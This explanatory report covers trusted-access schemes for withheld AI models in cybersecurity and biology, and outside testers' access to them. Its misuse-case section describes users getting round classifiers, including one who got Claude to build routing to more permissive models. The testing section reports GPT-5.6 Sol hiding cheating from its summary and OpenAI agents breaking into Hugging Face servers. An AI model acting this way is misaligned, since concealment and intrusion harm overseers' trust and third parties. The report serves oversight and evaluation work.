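In May OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. It showed how the access levels differed with an example based on a critical flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. In the example, a user wants a working exploit to check that a repair worked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a safer tool, such as a scanner. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. When the user asks to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack.

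That last request does not show whether the user has permission, so OpenAI paired the model with stronger verification and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI mainly wanted to make the model more willing to help and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

By August OpenAI was running the scheme under Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes the scheme's two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for authorised vulnerability research and for testing exploits, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

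The gap between these tiers is about as wide as the gap between Anthropic's lower two. In OpenAI's tests of advanced requests, such as developing an exploit chain or bypassing a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% and the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Its Most Permissive Cybersecurity Model Yet* that Sol completed only 2% through Daybreak Blue. Approval for the lower tier may help a lot with defensive work, but it hardly increases the help someone can get with an attack.

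OpenAI extended the scheme in the autumn. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Later that month it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government for defending civilian infrastructure. In April, by contrast, it was not offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies, though it was discussing access with them.

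The newest model in the scheme is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that it comes with extra identity requirements and more frequent checks with OpenAI when a customer requests something high-risk. OpenAI found that the model beats its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Unlike GPT-5.5-Cyber, it therefore gives Red customers extra skill as well as fewer refusals.

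### Fixed criteria and case-by-case review

OpenAI wants to decide who gets access by clear, objective criteria and to automate the decisions over time. Its examples are identity verification and "know your customer" checks, a practice taken from banking. OpenAI argues that people cannot review every defender by hand, and it also cites fairness. Fouad Matin, who works on cyber safety at OpenAI, told Axios in April that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

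This is a strong argument against Glasswing as it was in April. A hospital's security team had as much right to defend itself as a bank's, but the bank was far more likely to be on Anthropic's list. Automatic rules also give a company less room to favour its friends or its largest customers.

Automatic rules can use only what applicants can document. A passport shows who someone is, if the check works, and a certificate shows that they passed an exam. Neither shows that they have permission to attack a particular system at a particular time. A person who reads the contract or calls the client is more likely to find that out. OpenAI conceded in May that wider access depends on stronger confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they are authorised to do so. It had not automated those checks, and it gave its most permissive model only to a small group.

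Anthropic has moved the other way, with requirements for Red Team Access that are fairly close to the objective criteria OpenAI says it wants. The small testing firm can count its certified staff, check its registration date and make a good guess at the result before it applies. Human judgement matters most in Specialized Access. Anthropic also keeps the right to narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

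OpenAI may still be more open than Anthropic to bug hunters who work alone. It included researchers among the first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber, and Faisal describes Daybreak Red as open to people and organisations that pass its approval process. Anthropic's restriction to organisations is easier to enforce, since an organisation has a registration, a security programme and other staff who might notice misuse. But it also shuts out skilled individuals, however honest they are.

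### Approved but still blocked

Approved defenders may still have requests refused. Before GPT-5.4-Cyber, some of OpenAI's cyber partners complained that its models sometimes would not answer dual-use questions, and OpenAI designed the new model partly in response. Anthropic warns people in all three of its tiers that the model or its classifiers may still block work that their tier allows, though the company is trying to reduce these mistakes. Anthropic's programme also leaves the safeguards for other subjects in place, so the biology filters could still block requests from a security team at a biology laboratory.

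Other blocks are administrative. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan and its API, approval takes effect only once an administrator assigns it to the right group of users. In the API console, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone, which could interrupt an investigation.

Users raised a different complaint at the end of October, after OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share data. Some users feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with their businesses. Matin told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent misuse. In its first message, however, OpenAI had described the purpose as improving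 models, "including" stronger safeguards, so the users' reading was reasonable.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

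The October totals are much larger. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical. The Hacker News and the Reuters report both take these numbers from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm them. The partner data come from a survey of only some partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which is possible but depends on what the other partners found.

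These totals don't show how many flaws were repaired. The best public evidence on repairs concerns open-source software, where Anthropic reports flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. By late May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 suspected flaws in open-source projects as high or critical severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

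In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic's answer to both points was that researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, because attackers can also learn from the publication where to look, and that much of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

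By November the 90-day explanation was weaker. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings as of 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. In about two months the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates.

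VulnCheck overstates the problem when it calls this "a staggering failure". The record leaves out the partners' own code, where a company can fix a flaw without waiting for a volunteer, as Mozilla did. It also seems to miss some open-source fixes. VulnCheck itself noted that in September the record showed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. And nobody has verified most of the 37,966 findings, since Anthropic's October total for verified open-source flaws was only 5,500.

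Maintainers have still fixed only a tiny fraction of the findings by any count. VulnCheck found 442 entries in the CVE list that it could credit to Anthropic. Even if maintainers had fixed all of them, that would be little more than 1% of the findings.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442, and doubts that the flaws are as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. The low number is weaker evidence than it looks, because a programme that found dangerous flaws and got them fixed before attackers noticed would produce the same result.

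OpenAI's published figures focus more on repairs. The company said that by April, Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of high or critical flaws. In November it reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and written exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and that the owners had patched all these flaws. These are selected successes, though, and do not show what share of the flaws found by OpenAI's models gets fixed.

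Anthropic has tried to relieve the bottleneck with money and faster bug reports. In August it offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which sends AI-written reports to open-source projects without human review. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that only projects that opt in receive them.

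Skipping the review gets reports out sooner but leaves the maintainers to do the checking. In early results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic claims in its record that 94.2% of its findings are real, but in this one project the maintainers had confirmed fewer than a quarter of the reports they had assessed.

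On 8 October, as it launched the scanner, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Admitting more defenders will not solve this if they mainly report more flaws. The people who have to write the patches are often outside the scheme, and the organisations that use the software then have to install them. They may have little time, because in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or as early as December 2026, possibly without safeguards.

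## Admitting biologists and biodefence teams

A patch for a software flaw may take months to write, but it can then reach millions of computers within days. Biology has no equivalent for a pathogen that is already spreading, because vaccine makers have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine before doctors can start giving it to people one at a time. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine research, hopes to cut the development of a new vaccine to 100 days, but a contagious disease can travel round the world in less time.

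Approving the wrong person does more harm in biology than in cybersecurity. If an AI company finds a criminal among its approved penetration testers, it can close the account, and the victims can usually rebuild their systems. But there may be no remedy if the company has helped someone make a dangerous pathogen. It can therefore reasonably turn away many more honest applicants in biology than in cybersecurity to avoid that mistake.

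### What a scientist's credentials show

A degree in virology, publications and a post in a secure laboratory are good evidence that someone has a legitimate use for a powerful biology model. But a weapons maker would need the same training and much of the same equipment, so the people who pass a credential check are also the people most able to make a weapon.

How much this matters depends on whom the AI helps. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work related to virology, some with help from mid-2025 models. The models gave no statistically significant advantage overall, but so many people in both groups failed that the trial could easily have missed a real advantage. There were also signs that the models helped with some individual steps.

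If AI mainly helps novices, credentials are a good filter, because novices have none. But newer models may also help experts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities not available anywhere else. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably still run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state can supply its scientists with genuine degrees, employers and laboratories, so credential checks may not exclude them.

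The work itself is often just as ambiguous. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from studying toxic components of snake venom.

### What the public model still blocks

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the broad classifier that had kept most biology requests away from Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

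The change helped patients, students and clinicians most, since they could now ask Fable 5 to explain a laboratory result or help with a clinical task and usually get an answer. Professional researchers gained much less because the classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

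Further training can teach a classifier to recognise a patient's question about a blood test, but is much less likely to teach it to tell whether a virologist or a penetration tester is honest. The companies have therefore turned to vetting the people who make these requests.

### OpenAI's biology schemes

OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent with stronger safeguards. It recognised that its standard safeguards would obstruct some legitimate researchers. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that have a service agreement with it. When choosing institutions, OpenAI considers how well they are governed, including their biosafety and security controls.

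According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a specialised model called GPT-Rosalind followed in April 2026. It supports research in biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. OpenAI presents it as a tool for comparing possible drug targets, assessing how a genetic variant could change a protein, and planning experiments. It can also troubleshoot laboratory protocols, which is useful to any biologist, including one who intends harm.

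OpenAI requires applicants for trusted access to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on behalf of the people who will use the model. Their research purpose must also fit their institution's mission, and OpenAI may ask for more documents. The purpose requirement would exclude a skin clinic that wanted help with dangerous viruses, but not a dishonest member of a virology institute, whose request would fit the mission.

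In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers developers of defensive tools free use of GPT-Rosalind for projects such as modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early and developing medical countermeasures. Universities, charities, mission-driven companies and government-linked groups anywhere in the world can apply. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

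At the same time, OpenAI extended access to selected American and allied government partners with approved public health or biodefence missions. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists several partners:

- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designs and evaluates possible medical countermeasures.
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model in protein engineering, partly to characterise emerging biological threats.
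- CEPI works on vaccines, including for an Ebola outbreak that was under way at the time.

Respectable biology and biodefence institutions have obvious reasons to want the model, but even their purely defensive work can produce knowledge that an attacker would want, because characterising a threat means learning what makes it dangerous. They therefore have to protect their results as well as their accounts.

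### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic took longer to admit biologists to its strongest models. In August 2026 it offered a plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories that let a principal investigator, the scientist in charge, verify their status and then add the rest of the laboratory. Even after this check, Anthropic limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on a separate scheme and enrolled the first participants.

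That scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. By November, vetted researchers could use Mythos 5.2 through it. Some safeguards still apply to them, much as OpenAI's special access is "less restricted" rather than unrestricted.

The looser safeguards may matter more to many laboratories than the choice of model. On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A verified laboratory that used Opus might therefore do almost as well on this kind of work as one that used Mythos.

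The 30-day storage of prompts and answers also applies to life scientists who use Mythos. Anthropic is preparing a system that would instead run the safety checks on data stored by the customer. Until it is ready, some cybersecurity customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing can keep it, but this exception does not cover the life sciences programme. A drug company may dislike handing over unpublished research, but if intent is so hard to judge from one request, Anthropic needs to be able to look back over many.

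### Which questions to reserve for verified scientists

A company that admits biologists still has to decide what to tell them. *BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, divides biological questions into three sets according to who should get an answer. In the table, DURC stands for dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research with notable potential for misuse.

| Set | Contents | Who should get an answer | Test questions |
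|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very narrow group of topics, such as obtaining dangerous live pathogens or evading checks on DNA orders | Almost nobody | 249 |
| Biomedical DURC | Detailed research methods that scientists need but others could misuse | Verified researchers | 149 |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, and general or well-known facts about risky topics | Everyone | 144 |

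Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 questions, and each question needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. The questions vary in tone and directness so that a model cannot do well just by refusing every question that contains a word like "dangerous". Developers can use them to test whether a model refuses too little or too much.

Biosecurity specialists could get access to the first set after further vetting, to test what a model can still do once its developer has added safeguards. Nobody else gets these answers, however good their credentials. At least for the worst material, this rule deals with the problem of the skilled and dishonest applicant, because passing the usual check does not give access to it.

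It works only if the first set is narrow and few honest scientists need what is in it. Marshall and colleagues argue that the set covers a tiny share of biological knowledge. The benchmark can't confirm this, because nearly half of its questions come from that set by design. For the same reason, a model's score is a poor guide to how often it would refuse working scientists in ordinary use.

A shared boundary would also help because, if each model refuses different things, a patient user can collect the missing pieces from several of them. No company can solve this problem alone, so SecureBio runs a public tracker of what leading models refuse and hopes that developers will adopt the same minimum standard.

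### Bringing the code to the data

Some biology models learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling that data before it reaches AI developers. Over 100 researchers endorsed the general idea at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on safety rules for early genetic engineering.

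There is some evidence that such controls would work. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans and many other organisms from its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. Researchers later improved its predictions by training it on some of the missing data, so the protection lasts only while that data is hard to get, as with Moonshot's cuts.

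The proposal sorts biological data into five levels. The lowest contains the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions. The highest contains data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms. For the upper levels, governments would fund trusted research environments, which are secured computer systems that hold the data. An approved scientist sends in a program to run on the data, and only results that pass a risk check come out.

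Medical researchers can already analyse patient records without taking them away, through OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would add strict identity checks, continuous monitoring and isolated machines. They would also stop users from exporting the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data.

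This arrangement depends less on the applicant's honesty than the AI companies' schemes do. A dishonest scientist who gained access could still learn from the results but should not be able to take away the whole dataset or a model trained on it. The old oracle proposals limited the machine's output for a similar reason.

Nobody has shown that these environments can handle very large AI training runs. The restrictions would apply only to new data, since no one can recall what is already public. They would also lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. The levels assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more hazardous than its genetic sequence. Some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and if that approach keeps improving, the levels will need redrawing.

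### Clearance for listed pathogens

The United States has vetted people who handle dangerous pathogens for more than 20 years. A laboratory must register to possess any organism or toxin that is on the government's list of "select agents", and everyone who will have access must pass an FBI security risk assessment. The FBI searches its databases for specific reasons to refuse, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or suspected involvement in terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous agents, the employer must also judge whether each person is suitable and continue to monitor them.

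A database search can reveal a past conviction but not a plan that someone has kept secret. Congress created these checks after an attack that may have come from such a person. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI eventually attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a security clearance who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an experienced member of a biodefence team, and any scheme based on credentials would have admitted him.

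The case against Ivins never went to trial because he killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him. The Justice Department concluded that he acted alone and closed the investigation in 2010. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence and reported in 2011 that it was consistent with the anthrax having come from a flask in Ivins's care but could not by itself establish the source. The committee took no position on his guilt. Investigators had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the Justice Department later cleared.

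A separate panel of mostly medical experts studied Ivins's psychiatric records and found that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance if the army had known about it. Better background checks might have kept him away from anthrax, whether or not he sent the letters. But most people with a history of mental illness are not dangerous, and a scheme that refused them all would lose many good scientists and discourage others from seeking treatment.

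Anthrax laboratories also had an advantage over AI companies because they employed the people they had to judge. Colleagues saw Ivins every day for years. An AI company sees an application and then the applicant's prompts, so it has to rely on the applicant's employer to notice most of what matters.

### Checks on people who order DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are in a position more like an AI company's, because they sell to strangers in many countries. Many compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A group of leading suppliers agreed in 2009 to do both, and the US government recommended both in guidance published in 2010.

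Outsiders have got past these checks in tests. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA using an invented company name, a mobile phone number and a free email address. The supplier posted it to a home in north London. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the pieces.

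The first test shows a clear failure to check the customer, though it predates the industry's agreement. The second is less informative about customer checks because the disguise was meant mainly to fool the software that screens sequences. Both suggest that written rules do not show how carefully a supplier applies them, and that AI companies would learn more about their own schemes by testing them with fake applicants.

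DNA screening and laboratory clearance make the AI companies' own vetting somewhat less critical. Someone who fools OpenAI or Anthropic gets information and advice but still needs materials and a place to work, so an impostor would have to pass several checks run by different organisations. The extra checks add much less protection against a genuine scientist with bad intentions, as the FBI believed Ivins to be, because such a person could pass all of them with the same credentials.

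### Scientists in the 2026 misuse cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives five examples of people using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The users were all working scientists or services that supplied scientists, and they had got around Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions.

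The first case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to enhance a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The application described civilian researchers, but the work would take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service that stored no data.

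Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The operator also changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The research on the virus continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked this kind of research, so the researcher used two of its weakest models instead, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two provided mainly clerical help with analysis and study design.

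They did nothing in the third case. A customer of a reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including its central hypothesis and experimental design, on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, saying they wanted to find painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifiers mostly let this work through, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe.

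Nobody outside these projects knows what the scientists intended, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calls the cases "potential plots", which goes further than the evidence. Anyone in a banned country has to hide to use Claude at all, even to study something harmless, so the secrecy does not by itself show harmful intent. The request to keep the toxins' identities vague is harder to explain that way, since it concerned reports for the researcher's own programme, but it could still reflect ordinary secrecy about state research.

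Scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An interviewer who asked them about their intentions could have received honest, reassuring answers.

Vetting would probably have kept all five groups out of the Life Sciences Verification Program because of their locations, but they never needed to be admitted. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos, and in the last three the ordinary models gave useful help without special permission. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to block much more biology for the public or check everyone who opens an account. Blocking more biology would send many more honest scientists through vetting. Checking every account would require checks good enough to catch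 the false identities that the platform's operator used to regain access.

Anthropic concludes that trusted access is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". The cases partly support this by showing that a classifier cannot determine a user's intent from a technical question, and that the user's institution and pattern of activity provide information the question lacks. They are weaker evidence that vetting can determine intent, because the applicants would have been real scientists with real projects.

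In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States, with American public funding, made bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. The researchers argued that this would help the world recognise a coming pandemic. Many scientists thought the work reckless, but few suspected the researchers of making weapons. If a vetting scheme admitted those laboratories and refused the researcher in Anthropic's second case, the main reason would be location, and the decision would depend on a judgement of governments as much as of people.

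There are good reasons to refuse access to researchers at a hostile state's institutions when its government may be running a weapons programme, but doing so also shuts out a lot of harmless research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to such institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

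## Admitting outside researchers who test the models

Some applicants for a withheld model want to check whether the developer's account of it is right, whereas a biologist who applies wants to use its abilities. These testers include government institutes, nonprofits and academics, and they often need deeper access than any customer gets. The developer has a reason to turn away even honest testers, because a good one may find something that embarrasses the company or delays a release.

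The case for giving outside researchers special access grew as companies stopped publishing their strongest models. Bucknall and Trager (2023) warned in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* that keeping models on company servers makes outside safety research difficult. They suggested structured access for researchers too, with each given only as much access as their work requires.

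*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger case that auditors need more than black-box access, in which a tester sends questions to a model and reads its answers, much as a customer does. The paper argues for white-box access, which lets a tester examine and alter the model's internal workings, and for access to the developer's documents, data and internal test results.

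### What each kind of access reveals

When a public model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, a tester cannot tell whether it is able to. The tester can find out by using a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. This version shows roughly what a criminal could get by stealing the model or fully jailbreaking it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that testers can measure how much protection the safety classifiers provide if they can switch them on and off.

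Testers also ask for the model's reasoning text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies usually show customers only a summary. The full text can help testers tell whether a model cannot do a task or is holding back. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in its reasoning the model often described a strategy as cheating, then left it out of its summary for the user, according to the trade news site Forkast.

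Testers also want to train their own variants of a model, because a little extra training can reveal abilities that ordinary questions don't. Such testing matters most for models that customers can retrain themselves.

Some tests need the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the developer reveals the probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. The probabilities can also help an outsider work out the model's size and design, which developers usually keep secret.

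Internal records can reveal things that no test of the model would. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which Anthropic showed to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it made the threshold sound further away than Anthropic's own numbers suggested. After seeing the private data, METR (2026) agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

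The usefulness of all these kinds of access depends partly on how long testers have. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. In 2025 Anthropic gave the UK institute and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

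An investigation at OpenAI shows how much extra days can add. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search meant to find every agent that had used the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the later visits substantially deepened the team's understanding.

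*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any informative audit, partly because the results show how the system would behave in practice. Testers can use a helpful-only model to see what the safeguards have to block, but they need the ordinary product to find out whether the safeguards block it.

### What testers get in 2026

Access still depends mostly on what developers choose to give. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* listed what third parties had received so far: testing through an API, some private documents, reasoning text, helpful-only models, a single staff interview and private assurances about particular claims. None of these would let a tester examine a model's internals.

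Government testers also work largely by agreement. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the predecessor of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test major models before and after release. The American and British bodies both examined GPT-5.4-Cyber and Fable 5 in 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

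METR publishes the most detail about its terms. They appear in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its June summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, its September summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| METR's assessment | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Best internal models with full reasoning, private information about their use | Could redact private information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the final report |
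| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | API access, including full reasoning and a version without guardrails | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Hugging Face incident, July to August | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts, conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact private information |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days of API access with reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
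| Pace of research at Anthropic, August to October | Eleven weeks, internal data and staff surveys, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had |

The eleven-week assessment went far beyond testing a model through an API, but METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

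Some outside testing still relies on the older, shallower kind of access. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 through an API, with some information from Anthropic. The company could again review and edit METR's summary before its publication in November.

### European rules for choosing testers

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Exceptions include when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or when the company looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets.

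The code also covers testing after release. Signatories agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's reasoning text. Signatories must publish their criteria for judging evaluators' applications and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish findings.

These commitments are strong on paper, but their details are loose. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The code is more specific about time and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice what METR had with Mythos 5.1. But it lets the company choose its evaluators.

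Another European law takes that choice away from the company. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a route to internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European base. The regulator grants the status of "vetted researcher" to applicants who show that:

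- they belong to a research organisation, such as a university or a nonprofit institute whose main purpose is research;
- they are independent of commercial interests;
- their application discloses who is funding the research;
- they can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal information;
- they need the data they are asking for, for the period they propose, and the request is proportionate;
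- they will use it to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them;
- they will publish their results free of charge within a reasonable time.

A platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides. The regulator can also end a researcher's access after an investigation.

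OpenAI's application for GPT-Rosalind also checks affiliation and research purpose, which helps a company avoid dangerous customers. The European rules on funding, commercial interests and publication address a different danger, that researchers will depend on the company they should be scrutinising or keep quiet about what they find.

The bigger difference is who judges the answers. A platform cannot refuse researchers because it dislikes their earlier work, whereas an applicant for GPT-Rosalind has to satisfy OpenAI.

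Article 40 would need changes before it could serve as a model for testing AI. It gives access to platforms' data, so a researcher cannot use it to demand a helpful-only model or permission to train one. The affiliation rule would exclude a skilled tester who works alone, and almost certainly Accenture too. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) proposed that policymakers create an access programme with an independent mediator, which is closer to what AI testers need. It also called on companies to offer fast appeals when they block a researcher's account, and a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research.

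### When the company picks its testers

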